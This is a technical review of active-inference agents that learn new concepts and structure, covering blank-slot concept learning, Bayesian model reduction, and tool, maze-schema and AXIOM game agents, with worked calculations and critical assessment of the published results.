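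$$G(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(o)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left[q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s\mid\pi)\right]\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left[q(A\mid s,o,\pi)\,\|\,q(A)\right]\right]$$

The averages run over what the agent expects to observe if it follows the plan. In the first term, $P(o)$ comes from the preferences in C, so the score improves when the agent expects outcomes it prefers. The second term is how much the agent expects to learn about the current state, and the third is how much it expects to learn about A, the way states produce observations. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) uses a related version that adds together the risk of ending up away from preferred states and the ambiguity of the observations the agent would get in the states it reaches.

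The first term explains why the agent in the animal simulations answers cautiously. It can name an exact animal or just say "bird" or "fish". Suppose, for illustration, that C gives a score of 2 for naming the exact animal correctly, 1 for a correct "bird" or "fish", and −4 for a wrong answer. An agent that is certain it sees a bird, and 68% sure that the bird is a parrot, expects a score of 0.08 from answering "parrot" and 1 from answering "bird". It will say "parrot" only once it is more than 83% sure.

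The other two terms make the agent curious. An observation that settles a 50–50 question about the current state is worth $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, on the same scale. The agent will therefore look around before pursuing a reward if what it might learn is worth more than the reward it would give up.

The animal agent acquired its concepts without this curiosity. During learning, Smith and colleagues let it only watch, with no answers and no feedback, so that it had to form concepts without labels. The agent used expected free energy only afterwards, when they tested it.

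### Blank slots for new concepts

Each animal in the simulations is large or small, grey or colourful, and has wings or gills. That gives eight combinations, one for each animal: hawk, pigeon, parrot, parakeet, sturgeon, minnow, whale shark and clownfish. The agent works with these features directly and does not extract them from a picture.

The agent's list of hidden states has eight places from the start. To make the agent ignorant of an animal, Smith and colleagues replaced that animal's column in A with almost equal probabilities and a little random noise. The column then acts as a blank slot, a concept that predicts nothing in particular. They call filling this slot "effective" expansion, because the agent uses more states than before but its list stays the same length.

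The blank slot competes with the known concepts to explain each animal. Because its predictions are vague, it wins only when the known concepts predict badly, so the agent needs no separate novelty detector.

The numbers below are illustrative. Each of the seven known animal concepts assigns probability 0.98 to each of its features, the blank slot assigns 0.5 to every feature, and all eight states start equally likely. The agent then sees its first parrot, which is large, colourful and winged.

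| Concept | Features that do not fit | Likelihood | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank slot | – | 0.125 | 0.68 |
| Hawk | Colour | 0.019 | 0.10 |
| Parakeet | Size | 0.019 | 0.10 |
| Whale shark | Wings | 0.019 | 0.10 |
| Pigeon, sturgeon, clownfish | Two features each | 0.0004 each | 0.002 each |
| Minnow | All three | 0.000008 | 0.00004 |

The blank slot's likelihood is $0.5^3 = 0.125$, which is higher than the hawk concept's $0.98\times0.98\times0.02 \approx 0.019$. If the agent instead sees a hawk, which it already knows, the hawk concept has a likelihood of 0.94 and wins with probability 0.85.

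Once the agent has assigned the parrot mostly to the blank slot, it updates that slot's counts. If the slot began with one count for each value of each feature, it now has 1.68 for "large" and 1 for "small", and the counts for the other two features change in the same way. The slot therefore gives each of the parrot's features a probability of 0.63. The agent would assign a second parrot to this slot with probability 0.81, assuming the established concepts have too many counts to change noticeably. The software used in the simulations averages the logarithms of the probabilities, which would give somewhat different figures.

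The competition also depends on the number of features. With ten binary features, a blank slot spreads its predictions over 1,024 combinations. An animal that differs from a hawk in just one feature would have a likelihood of about 0.017 under the hawk concept and 0.001 under the blank slot, so the agent would treat it as an odd hawk. The blank slot would explain the animal better only if at least two features differed. Treating the animal as a hawk is reasonable if the odd feature is an accident of lighting, but it would make the agent slow to notice two species that differ in a single marking.

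### How much experience the slots need

Smith and colleagues first removed only the sturgeon from the agent's knowledge and showed it all eight animals equally often. After around 50 exposures, it identified sturgeons correctly in all 20 test trials. If those 50 exposures include all the animals, as the total of 2,000 does, only about six were of sturgeons. The agent had learned a new concept from a few unlabelled examples, and it would keep the concept because its counts had changed.

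They also tested it on harder versions, repeating each simulation eight times.

| What the agent had to learn | Accuracy after 2,000 exposures |
|---|---|
| One animal | 100% |
| Two animals | 98.75% on average |
| All four birds | 92.5% to 98.8% in six runs, 72.5% in two |
| All eight animals, knowing only birds from fish | 93% to 98% in seven runs, 84.4% in one |
| All eight animals, knowing nothing | 81% on average, ranging from 69% to 91% |

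The agent's mistakes usually came from concepts that were too broad. In one unsuccessful run, it confused parrots with hawks because it had learned a single concept of a large bird. When it started out knowing the difference between birds and fish, it mostly learned a good concept of each animal. Smith and colleagues compare this to the way children usually learn "dog" before "chihuahua".

The bottom row shows a poor result for such a small world. Two thousand exposures is about 250 per animal, and the animals' features never vary. A program that stored every new combination of features would need to see each animal only once. Storing combinations would fail in a noisier world, where the same hawk might look grey one day and brown another. The agent's probabilistic counts should cope better there, but these simulations did not test that.

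A separate test showed that the agent does not fill its blank slot unnecessarily. It knew seven animals and saw only those for 80 trials, and the slot stayed empty. It then saw the missing animal, a hawk, for 20 trials and learned it in that slot. The agent also left its blank slots empty when it started with four, five or six known animals and saw no new ones. It was much worse at avoiding duplicates when it had to learn every concept from nothing.

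### Freeing concepts that are not needed

Bayesian model reduction compares the agent's current model with simpler ones after the data have come in. The obvious way to compare models is to train each of them on the same data, which is slow. Model reduction avoids this when the models differ only in their priors. Da Costa and colleagues give the general rule for a full model with prior $p(\eta)$ and a reduced model with prior $p'(\eta)$, where $\eta$ stands for everything unknown and $d$ for the data:

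$$\frac{p'(d)}{p(d)}=\mathbb{E}_{p(\eta\mid d)}\left[\frac{p'(\eta)}{p(\eta)}\right]$$

The left-hand side is the ratio of the two models' evidence, which is the probability each model gave to the data. The right-hand side needs only the posterior the agent already has. If the reduced prior gives more probability than the full prior to the values the agent now believes are likely, the reduced model would have predicted the data better.

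For models that learn by counting, the rule becomes a short calculation. Let $a$ be the counts the agent started with and $\mathbf{a}$ the counts it has now. The reduced model starts with different counts $a'$, and would by now have reached $\mathbf{a}'=\mathbf{a}+a'-a$. Neacsu, Mirza and colleagues (2022), in *Structure learning enhances concept formation in synthetic Active Inference agents*, write the difference in log evidence as

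$$\Delta F=\ln B(\mathbf{a})+\ln B(a')-\ln B(a)-\ln B(\mathbf{a}'),\qquad B(a)=\frac{\prod_k\Gamma(a_k)}{\Gamma\left(\sum_k a_k\right)}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A negative $\Delta F$ favours the reduced model. The usual threshold for removing something is −3, which means that the reduced model is about 20 times as likely as the full one.

Suppose an agent has two concepts, each with a starting count of 1. The reduced model lowers the second concept's starting count to 0.1, which amounts to expecting that it will rarely be useful. After ten animals that all belong to the first concept, $\Delta F$ is −2.1, which favours the reduced model but does not reach the threshold. After 30 such animals it is −3.0, and the agent can clear the second concept. But if one of the first ten animals had belonged to the second concept, $\Delta F$ would have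 been +0.2, and the agent would have kept both.

Da Costa and colleagues warn against reducing a model before the agent has enough data, because the agent may fit its prior to chance features of its early experience. They suggest that an agent should infer states after every observation, update its counts less often, revise the model's structure less often still, and reduce the model least often. Friston and others have compared model reduction to sleep, when the brain receives little sensory information and weakens many of the connections it strengthened during the day.

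### Recovering the right number of animals

Smith and colleagues applied model reduction to D, the agent's counts of how often it had met each animal. The agent began with eight blank concepts and saw between two and seven kinds of animal, 250 times each. It then compared the full model with reduced ones that kept only some of its concepts, and chose the model with the most evidence. Ideally it would keep one concept for each kind of animal and reset the others for future use. The researchers ran 100 simulations for each number of kinds.

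| Animals shown | Runs that kept the right number | Most common number kept | Runs where the right number came second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 56 | 7 | 12 |
| 6 | 69 | 6 | 20 |
| 5 | 80 | 5 | 12 |
| 4 | 45 | 4 | 14 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 (89 runs) | 55 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 (57 runs) | 0 |

With three animals, the agent usually kept only two concepts, one of them too broad, such as "colourful fish" of any size. With two animals, it always kept too many concepts, either four or five. It had learned two or three copies each of "bird" and "fish", and model reduction did not remove the duplicates.

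The reason is probably that D records how many times the agent has used each concept but not what the concept looks like. If sightings of a bird are divided evenly between two identical concepts, both have plenty of counts, and neither appears redundant. Comparing the concepts' columns in A would reveal the duplication. Smith and colleagues considered applying the reduction to A but chose D because it gave them fewer models to compare. They left merging similar concepts for later work.

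Duplicate concepts can even lower a model's complexity, which measures how far beliefs have moved from the prior. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) points out that adding states can have this effect, because many estimates may each move a little instead of a few moving a lot. The agent in the simulations initially expected eight equally common animals, so dividing two animals among five concepts stays closer to that expectation than using two concepts and leaving six empty.

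Smith and colleagues then gave the agent a perfect A matrix, which specified what every animal looked like, so the agent only had to learn which animals were present. Model reduction found the right concepts in every run. The reduction rule therefore works when each animal is reliably assigned to its own concept. That isn't guaranteed for an agent that is still learning its concepts, which is the kind of agent that most needs reduction.

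### The one-shot test

To test generalisation, Smith and colleagues replaced the naming task with a yes-or-no question about whether the animal could be seen from a distance. The right answer was "yes" only for animals both large and colourful, on the assumption that the others would blend into the sky or water. The agent had concepts for seven animals and a blank slot in place of the eighth. The researchers switched learning off and showed it the missing animal 20 times.

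When the missing animal was the parrot, the only known animal with a "yes" answer was the whale shark, but the agent still said "yes" to the parrot every time. It also said "no" every time the missing animal was the minnow. The researchers report the same success in every other case they tried.

A person could get the parrot right by noticing that the whale shark is the only known animal that is both large and colourful. The agent, as the paper describes it, cannot represent such a rule. It represents animals as a single list, and its expectations about the right answer depend on which item is present. Size and colour are observations that help it choose the item, but it has no separate states for them that it could connect to the answer. Its answer for the parrot must therefore come either from the known animals that resemble a parrot or from the blank slot.

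The known animals make the wrong answer, "no", more probable. In the illustrative numbers above, the hawk, the parakeet and the whale shark each have a probability of about 0.10, and two of the three have the answer "no". If the blank slot is neutral about the answer, the overall probability is 0.56 for "no" and 0.44 for "yes". Making the known concepts more precise brings the two figures closer together, but "yes" never overtakes "no". A matching network, which weights the answers of known examples by their similarity to the new one, would have the same problem.

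The minnow is a much easier case because its three nearest neighbours, the pigeon, the sturgeon and the clownfish, all have the answer "no". Even with a neutral slot, the probability of "no" is 0.66. The parrot is therefore the more informative test, and the result depends on what the blank slot already predicted about the answer.

Smith and colleagues write that the slot "predicted all observations equally". Taken literally, that includes the feedback on whether the agent's answer was right. But a slot that was neutral about the answer should not produce "yes" in 100% of trials with the parrot. Random noise in the slot might break a near tie, and would break it the same way each time if the noise stayed the same across trials, but "no" would be as likely as "yes". More plausibly, the researchers blanked out the slot's predictions about size, colour, and wings or gills, and left its correct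 answer to the question in place. This is an inference from the results, because Smith and colleagues do not specify how they set the slot's predictions about the answer.

If this explanation is right, the agent recognised that the parrot was none of the seven animals it knew, then used the answer its designers had already stored for the eighth. This is recognition by elimination, which is useful but is not generalisation from the whale shark to the parrot. To test this, the researchers could store the answer "no" in the blank slot and show the agent a parrot. If it then said "no", that would show its earlier success came from the stored answer.

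An agent with separate hidden states for size and colour could pass the test through genuine generalisation. It could learn from the whale shark that being large and colourful goes with "yes", and apply this to the parrot whether or not it had a concept of parrots. The parrot would be a new configuration of familiar features, so the agent would not need a new slot.

With learning switched off, the twentieth parrot was also as unfamiliar to the agent as the first. So the test is at best a test of one-shot inference. It did not involve the agent's ability to change its model, which is the main attraction of the approach.

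### Limits of the blank-slot approach

Smith and colleagues present the work as a proof of principle. They acknowledge that nobody has shown the method would succeed with more features and concepts, that they tried only some of the possible settings, and that the agent is given its features, which a real learner would have to discover. They also did not test it against established models of how people learn categories.

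The agent also needs enough slots before it starts. With too few, it cannot learn every animal, but too many can leave it with duplicates, as the results with two animals show. Other Bayesian methods avoid a fixed limit by creating a category whenever the existing ones explain an observation badly enough. Smith and colleagues accept that these methods can handle an unlimited number of categories, but argue that it is less clear how a brain could carry them out.

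Their proposal implies that brains have spare capacity for new concepts. They know of no direct evidence for unused cortical columns, the small groups of neurons that would act as slots in their account. But they point to "silent synapses", connections between neurons that can remain inactive into adulthood until new learning requires them. Silent synapses are compatible with the proposal, though a brain could use them in many other ways.

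### Learning about rooms and simplifying afterwards

Neacsu and colleagues apply the same ideas to an agent that acts while it learns. Its world has 16 rooms, each with a colour and a grid of 16 locations, one of which contains a reward. Two pairs of rooms are identical in colour and reward location, so there are only 14 kinds of room. The agent makes four moves in a room, choosing among 256 possible routes by their expected free energy, and then goes to another room.

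The researchers trained 120 agents in six groups, which made between 10 and 250 room visits. Half of the agents then went through model reduction, and all of them made another 100 visits with learning switched off. The agents with reduced models consistently collected more reward. Even those with only ten training visits performed almost as well as possible, although they had seen at most ten of the 16 rooms.

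Much of the knowledge behind this apparent generalisation to unseen rooms came from the researchers. In this study, model reduction meant choosing among 12 hypotheses about which colour goes with which room, which the researchers had written by hand to reflect what trained agents tended to learn. The four hypotheses they illustrate differ only in how they treat the two pairs of identical rooms, so an agent that adopted any of them would know the colours of rooms it had never entered. The agents also started with weak associations between each room's identity and its likely reward locations, so an agent that could identify a room by its colour had a good idea of where to go.

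Neacsu and colleagues mention the small number of hypotheses as a possible limitation, and ask what rules could determine which ones an agent should consider. There are far too many ways of matching 16 colours to 16 rooms to compare them all. Model reduction chooses quickly from a list of hypotheses, but it does not create the list. Xu and Tenenbaum's word learner also depended on a good short list.

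The study also found that information gain rose sharply after model reduction. Information gain measures how far the agent's beliefs moved from their starting point, so an agent that became equally certain of a false hypothesis could score just as high. The extra reward is therefore better evidence that the simplified models were useful.

After little training, model reduction often led the agents to treat each pair of identical rooms as a single room. Surprisingly, with more experience they came to prefer a hypothesis that kept both rooms and gave each a 50% chance of being the one they were in. All 20 agents with 250 visits favoured it. Neacsu and colleagues suggest that keeping both concepts may have some value as a flexible set of beliefs. But the agents could observe no difference between the two rooms, and they still did not free the spare concept for something else. Smith and colleagues'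 agent also failed to free its spare concepts when it learned several copies of "bird".

Preferences affected learning as expected free energy predicts. In most simulations, finding the reward had a score of 3, well above the 0.69 that comes from settling a 50–50 question. An agent with this score lowered to 0.5 gathered less reward but learned more about the rooms. The comparison was between single agents, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

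Neither simulation shows an agent learning something useful from one example of a new thing. Smith and colleagues' agent learned a new animal from about six examples when it already knew all the others, and Neacsu and colleagues tested theirs in the same 16 rooms it had trained in. An agent might need fewer examples if it could choose them. Smith and colleagues ended their paper by asking how an agent could look for observations that reveal the structure of its own model.

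Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, describe an agent that uses model reduction to score several possible models from its accumulated beliefs, then looks for the observations that would best distinguish between them. They demonstrate this on a three-ball puzzle that earlier work had used to simulate moments of insight. The agent still depends on having the right model among its candidates. AXIOM, a game-playing agent that grows its model and merges similar parts as it plays, depends less on a list of complete models.

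## Active-inference agents that reuse structure in new mazes, tool problems and games

Smith and colleagues' agent stored each animal as a single item in a list, so it could not apply what it knew about one large, colourful animal to another. Three later active-inference agents have models with more parts. A tool-using agent represents tools by the directions in which they reach, a maze agent stores the order of its goals separately from their locations, and a game-playing agent called AXIOM divides the screen into objects. In each case the designers supplied some of the structure and the agent learned the rest, so the results are hard to interpret unless we know which parts the agent learned.

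### Working out an unfamiliar tool

*Understanding Tool Discovery and Tool Innovation Using Active Inference* (Collis, Kinghorn and Buckley, 2023) distinguishes tool discovery, in which an animal stumbles on a new tool and repeats what worked, from tool innovation, in which it works out what kind of tool the problem needs and then makes it.

The simulated agent moves between two rooms and always starts in the left one. A reward lies in one of six surrounding rooms, which the agent cannot enter, so it has to reach in with a tool. The left room contains a vertical tool, V, which reaches north. The right room contains a horizontal tool, H, which reaches east and west. Picking up one tool while holding the other makes a compound tool, HV, which is the only one that reaches the northeast and northwest corners. At each step the agent can move, pick up a tool, drop everything or do nothing. It plans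 four steps ahead, comparing all 256 possible action sequences by their expected free energy.

The agent started with an accurate model of what it would observe in every state, including the reward. This model therefore specified which combination of room and tool would succeed. The agent had to learn the effects of all its actions from experience.

Collis and colleagues gave the agent two models. The unsplit model represents the tool as one hidden state with four values: nothing, V, H or HV. The agent has to learn separately what each action does for each value, so it learns nothing about picking up H while holding V from picking up each tool on its own. The split model replaces this state with two yes-or-no states, horizontal reach and vertical reach, which change independently. Once picking up a tool in the right-hand room has given the agent horizontal reach, it expects the same result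 whether or not it already has vertical reach.

Suppose the agent is in the right-hand room holding V, needs both kinds of reach, and has never tried picking up or dropping anything in this situation. It starts with uniform beliefs about the effects of untried actions. In the unsplit model, picking up and dropping could each lead to any of the four tool states, so the agent gives each action a one-in-four chance of producing HV. In the split model, the agent already knows that picking up a tool here gives horizontal reach, but not whether it would keep its vertical reach, so it gives picking up an even chance of producing HV. Dropping stays at one in four because its effects on both kinds of reach are unknown, so picking up H is the best choice.

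To test this, the researchers gave both versions of the agent ten runs with the reward in each of the four rooms that need a single tool. They then moved the reward to the northeast room. The shortest solution takes three steps: pick up V, move right, pick up H. The agent with the split model found it on the first attempt, although it had never held the compound tool. The agent with the unsplit model averaged about five steps, because it had to find the compound tool by exploring.

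In the northwest room, the agent with the split model was only slightly faster than its rival. It had never tried dropping tools in the left-hand room with nothing in its hands, and its drive to gain information led it to repeat this useless action until it had nothing more to learn. It then found the shortest solution, which takes four steps. When Collis and colleagues made both agents ignore information gain during the test, the agent with the split model found the shortest solution immediately and the other still did not. This is good evidence that the agent with the split model already had the knowledge it needed. But the researchers could not explain why its strong preference for the reward had not outweighed such a small gain in information.

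Collis and colleagues call this one-shot generalisation. Strictly, it is zero-shot, because the agent had no examples of the compound tool before it made one. It did have 40 practice runs with the separate tools. Even so, it combined familiar properties in a new way, which is the kind of generalisation that Smith and colleagues' parrot test was supposed to show.

The most useful step, however, was the researchers' decision to describe tools by horizontal and vertical reach. They acknowledge that they "play the role of an intelligent designer" here, and suggest that Smith and colleagues' spare slots and model reduction might let an agent find such a description itself. It is hard to see how these methods could do that, at least in the form Smith and colleagues used, because spare slots add items to a list, while this agent would have to discover that its four tools are combinations of two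 properties with two values each.

### Familiar goals in new places

The maze agent separates an abstract pattern from its surroundings. Psychologists call such a pattern a schema. For example, someone who has eaten in a few restaurants knows that customers order, then eat, then pay. In a new restaurant, they only have to find out where to sit and whom to pay.

Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience*, modelled their agent on an experiment by El-Gaby and colleagues. Rodents in a maze with a three-by-three grid of wells collected rewards by visiting four of the wells in a fixed order, A, B, C, D and then A again. In each new block of trials the four goals moved to different wells, but the animals still had to visit them in a cycle. When experienced animals found D in a new block, they headed quickly for A.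 This showed that they had learned the pattern, because an animal that had learned only a list of places would have had no reason to do so.

The simulated agent has two levels, each with its own generative model. The lower level handles navigation among 105 locations. It observes only the colour of the tile under the agent, and there are six colours, so it has to work out the agent's location from the sequence of tiles crossed. The upper level represents progress through the task. It has one action, "move to the next goal", and learns only when the agent receives a reward.

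The grounding likelihood connects the two levels. For each abstract goal, it gives the probability that the goal is at each location in the maze. The upper level uses it to turn "go to B" into a destination, and the lower level then plans a route. When the goals move, the agent can keep the cycle and the map and has to relearn only the grounding likelihood.

The table works by counting, as did the concepts of Smith and colleagues' agent. Each goal $g$ has a count $\alpha_{gs}$ for every location $s$. The agent updates the counts and reads them out as probabilities:

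$$\alpha_{gs}\leftarrow\alpha_{gs}+\eta\,\hat s_s,\qquad P(s\mid g)=\frac{e^{\gamma\alpha_{gs}}}{\sum_{s'}e^{\gamma\alpha_{gs'}}}$$

If the agent finds a reward, $\hat s$ is 1 for its current location and 0 elsewhere, and the learning rate $\eta$ is 1. If it finds nothing, $\hat s$ is shared equally among the other locations and $\eta$ is 0.05. The number $\gamma$ sets how strongly the agent acts on differences between the counts.

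Whether one reward is enough depends on $\gamma$. With 105 locations and equal starting counts, a single reward at one location raises its probability to 0.995 if $\gamma$ is 10, so the agent would almost certainly go back there for the same goal. The probability is only 0.16 if $\gamma$ is 3 and 0.03 if $\gamma$ is 1, so the agent would usually look somewhere else. A step that brings no reward has much less effect because it adds only about 0.0005 to the count of each of the other locations.

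### One block's schema in 39 others

Van de Maele and colleagues tested several agents on 40 blocks of 10,000 steps each. All the agents had the same pre-trained navigation level, to match the rodents' familiarity with the maze before they learned the task. The new blocks therefore rearranged the goals in a maze the agents could already navigate.

One agent learned its schema in advance from 50,000 steps of random wandering in the first block, and another learned its schema during the test. Both started each block without knowing where the goals were. The comparison agents had no schema and learned the actual sequence of locations for each block, after training on either 20 or all 40 blocks. The table shows how many more steps, on average, each agent took to collect four rewards than the agent that learned its schema in advance. The shortest possible route averages 32 steps.

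| Agent | Earlier training on the task | Extra steps per four rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Schema learned in advance | One block | – |
| Schema learned during the test | None | 0.2 |
| No schema | All 40 blocks | 12.6 |
| No schema | 20 blocks | 80.7 |
| Random choice of goals | None | 249 |

Using the schema it learned from one block, the agent earned reward at nearly the best possible rate in the other 39. The agent trained on all 40 blocks failed to settle on a good solution in three of them, probably because it confused their goal locations with those of other blocks. The average difference between these two agents was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 2.6 fewer steps to 27.8 more). The one-block agent's clearest advantage was over the agent trained on 20 blocks, which did badly on goal arrangements it had not seen.

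These averages cover 10,000 steps per block, long enough for hundreds of trips round the maze. For evidence of fast transfer, the researchers looked at the first journey from D back to A. By then, an agent has had to search for all four goals, because the schema doesn't contain their locations. But the agent can use the schema to infer that A comes next, which saves a fifth search.

With $\gamma$ at 10, the agent that had learned the schema in advance took the shortest path to A in every block. The agent that learned during the test took a longer route in the first block and a much shorter one in later blocks. A third version, which had to relearn the schema each time, never reached the shortest path. With $\gamma$ at 1 or 3, Van de Maele and colleagues found no measurable benefit on this test. They attribute this to exploration, which fits the arithmetic above, since one reward at these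 settings barely makes the agent prefer the place where it found A. The comparison between the first and later blocks is rough, because the first block is a single arrangement of goals and the later figure is an average over 39.

The agent saves a mapping from a familiar pattern onto new surroundings. This mapping is stored as counts in the agent's model, so finding a goal is also one-shot learning in the strict sense. The original agent erases the mapping at the end of each block, but another version keeps its mappings and adds a new one when none of those saved fits its observations well enough. This version reached 95% of the best possible reward rate about 500 steps sooner than the original when earlier blocks came up again, but had no advantage when every block was new.

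### When two goals share a place

In a harder version of the task, the second and fourth goals are at the same location, so the cycle is A, B, C, B. An agent that has just found a reward at B should go to C if it came from A, and to A if it came from C. The location and the reward are the same in both cases, so the agent can't use either to decide where to go next.

Van de Maele and colleagues solved this with cloned states, an idea from earlier work on learning maps of ambiguous places. The upper level has two states, or clones, for each observation. Both clones of B predict the same thing, but one follows A and leads to C, while the other follows C and leads to A. The agent works out which clone it is in from its recent history. The navigation level uses the same method to tell apart the many locations that share a colour.

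With clones, the agents again reached nearly the best possible rate of reward. Without them, the agents took about 13 more steps to collect four rewards and earned nearly 400 fewer rewards in 10,000 steps. The agents learned which clone to use where, but the researchers had chosen the number of clones.

The agent has only one schema and cannot create another. If the cycle grew to five goals, the agent would have to learn the new pattern without being able to extend the old one. The researchers suggest adding a new schema whenever the existing ones fail, as they did with mappings, but they have not built this.

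They also compared the agent with recordings from the rodents' frontal cortex. El-Gaby and colleagues had found many neurons that tracked progress towards the next goal, whichever goal it was. A quantity used in the agent's planning rises similarly as the agent approaches each goal, although it measures distance rather than progress. But the model also has states that represent the same abstract goal in every block, and the rodent study found no neurons that did this. The comparison is qualitative, and the agent's success does not show that rodents solve the task the same way.

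### Building a model of a game from single events

Unlike the tool and maze agents, which began with most of their hidden states in place, AXIOM starts each game with a nearly empty model and adds to it as it plays. Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025) tested it on Gameworld 10k, a set of ten simple video games they designed for agents with only 10,000 steps to learn each one. People can learn the games, which include versions of Pong and Breakout, within minutes. AXIOM receives the screen's pixels as input, gains a point for a success and loses one for a failure.

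The agent has four mixture models, each of which explains data as coming from several clusters, or components.

- The slot model groups pixels into objects by their colour and position.
- The identity model sorts objects into types by their colour, width and height, so that what the agent learns about one bomb applies to the next.
- The transition model contains a library of simple movements, such as falling or moving left. All objects share the library.
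- The recurrent model predicts which movement comes next and whether the agent will gain or lose a point. It uses the object's position and type, the nearest other object and the agent's action.

Suppose the ball in Breakout gets past the paddle for the first time. The slot model locates the ball, the identity model recognises its type, and the transition model has a component for its steady downward movement. But the recurrent model has no component that predicts the loss of a point when the ball reaches the bottom of the screen, so the agent adds one.

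The rule for doing so resembles the competition between known animals and a blank slot. For a new observation $y$, AXIOM scores how well each existing component $c$ predicts it, and compares the best score with a threshold:

$$\ell_c=\mathbb{E}_{q(\Theta_c)}\left[\log p(y\mid\Theta_c)\right],\qquad \tau=\log p_0(y)+\log\alpha$$

$\Theta_c$ stands for the component's parameters, $p_0(y)$ is the probability density that an empty component gives to the observation, and $\alpha$ sets how readily the model adds components. If the best score is at least $\tau$, AXIOM assigns the observation to that component and updates it. Otherwise it creates a new component centred on the observation, unless it has reached its fixed maximum number of components.

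For example, if an empty component gives the lost point a density of 0.01 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the threshold is $\log 0.001$, or −6.9. An existing component that gives it a density of 0.0001 scores about −9.2, so AXIOM adds a new one. This is one-shot learning in the strict sense, because a single event permanently changes the model's structure. AXIOM also avoids one problem with Smith and colleagues' design, in which the agent starts with a supply of blank concepts that can turn into duplicates.

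### Merging what belongs together

A component built from one event applies only to similar events. If the ball falls past the paddle near the left wall, the new component predicts a lost point there but provides little information about misses on the right. After several misses, AXIOM has several components, each covering a small stretch of the bottom edge.

Every 500 steps the agent generates data from its own model and uses it to test whether pairs of similar components in the recurrent model can be merged. It keeps each merge that predicts the next reward and movement at least as well as the separate components, as measured by the evidence lower bound. The merged component can cover the gaps between the original events, so the agent comes to expect a lost point anywhere along the bottom of the screen. This form of Bayesian model reduction compares what components predict, unlike the version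 that left Smith and colleagues' agent with several copies of "bird".

Heins and colleagues compared AXIOM with two neural-network agents known for learning quickly from pixels. DreamerV3 learns a model of its world and trains on experience simulated by that model, while BBF learns the value of actions directly. The table gives the total score over 10,000 steps, averaged over ten runs. The last column shows results for a version of AXIOM that never merges components.

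| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate (fly through gaps) | −90 | −90 | −114 | −87 |
| Bounce (Pong) | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross (cross a busy road) | −68 | −48 | −27 | −34 |
| Drive (avoid other cars) | −49 | −37 | −45 | −67 |
| Explode (catch bombs) | 180 | 101 | 35 | 165 |
| Fruits (catch fruit, dodge rocks) | 182 | 86 | 60 | 141 |
| Gold (collect coins, avoid dogs) | 190 | −26 | −21 | 45 |
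| Hunt (collect items, avoid obstacles) | 206 | 4 | 6 | 48 |
| Impact (Breakout) | 189 | 122 | 168 | 197 |
| Jump (jump over obstacles) | −55 | −96 | −55 | −45 |

AXIOM had the highest mean score of the three agents in six games and tied for the highest in two. Its lead was very large in Gold and Hunt. Without merging, its score fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt. The player moves freely around the screen in both games, so an agent that cannot generalise from one position to another has a lot to learn.

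In the games Cross and Drive, AXIOM's mean score was lower than those of both its rivals, BBF and DreamerV3. This contradicts the claim by Heins and colleagues that AXIOM did at least as well as both in every game. The variation between runs is too small to explain its deficit against DreamerV3 in Cross or against BBF in Drive.

Curiosity is part of the problem in Cross. Early collisions are informative, so the agent keeps hitting different cars. When the researchers removed the information-gain term, the score rose from −68 to −7, but only because the agent stopped trying to cross after the first few collisions. Merging also lowered the score. It combined all the safe positions into one familiar situation, so the agent had less reason to visit the far side of the road. Without merging, each new position remained worth exploring, and the score was −34.

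The neural agents also had very little time to learn. Given 100,000 steps on Hunt, BBF matched the score AXIOM had reached after 10,000, but DreamerV3 made no measurable progress. On Gold, both improved but levelled off below AXIOM's score. On most of the games where AXIOM leads, its advantage is therefore mainly that it learns faster, but on Hunt and Gold there may be more to it than speed.

AXIOM was much smaller than its rivals, with 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Updating its model took 18 milliseconds per step, far less than for either rival, but planning took another 252 to 534 milliseconds. In total, training on a game took about half an hour for both AXIOM and BBF, and two and a half hours for DreamerV3.

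### Changing the look of a game midway

To see whether AXIOM could reuse what it had learned, Heins and colleagues changed each game's appearance after 5,000 steps but kept the rules the same. In one test they turned squares into circles and triangles. In the other they changed the colours of the objects and the background.

The new shapes had little effect on AXIOM. Its model represents shape only as width and height, which can be the same for a circle and a square. The new colours often lowered its score briefly, because AXIOM treated the recoloured objects as new types and had to relearn how they behaved.

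The researchers then removed colour from the features the agent used to identify objects, so that it would match the recoloured objects to old types by size. This prevented the drop in games such as Explode, where the objects differ in size. It did not help in Hunt, where helpful items and obstacles have the same shape. The fix was easy because the model has separate, readable values for colour and size, but the researchers had to know what had changed and make the fix themselves.

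Neither neural agent had trouble with the new shapes. DreamerV3 sometimes did worse for a while after the colours changed, while BBF seemed unaffected. Heins and colleagues suggest that BBF had learned so little by the halfway point that the change had little to disrupt. That is plausible, but it means the test cannot show which agent copes best with a new appearance once it knows a game well.

### The objection that designers did the hard part

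A critic could say that these agents generalise because their designers had already worked out what the tasks had in common. Horizontal and vertical reach are exactly the two properties the tool problem requires. The maze agent's single action, "move to the next goal", suits a task that always has a next goal. AXIOM assumes that the world consists of objects that move in simple ways and mostly affect their nearest neighbours, and its designers tested it on games they had built around such objects.

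Heins and colleagues accept that their priors "are themselves engineered rather than discovered autonomously", and say the next step is to learn them from data. They defend the priors as similar to what people bring to a new game, since even infants expect objects to move smoothly and continuously. They also kept their games simple because complicated graphics and physics in existing benchmarks can hide differences in how fast agents learn.

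Lake and colleagues gave a similar defence for building pen strokes into their program. It is somewhat stronger for AXIOM, because objects turn up in far more places than pen strokes do and the same AXIOM settings worked across ten games. Still, more specific knowledge helped further. When the researchers fixed the distance at which objects interact to a value suited to the game, the mean score rose in nine of the ten games. In Drive it rose from −49 to −22, well ahead of both neural agents. How fast the agent learns clearly depends on how much its designers know about the game.

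Van de Maele and colleagues, who designed the maze agent, point out that neither cloned states nor the grounding likelihood is specific to space, and that earlier researchers have used cloned states to model sequences of letters. The method could therefore apply more widely, but they tested it only on cycles of four goals. A stronger test would include tasks with several different patterns and require the agent to discover which one applies.

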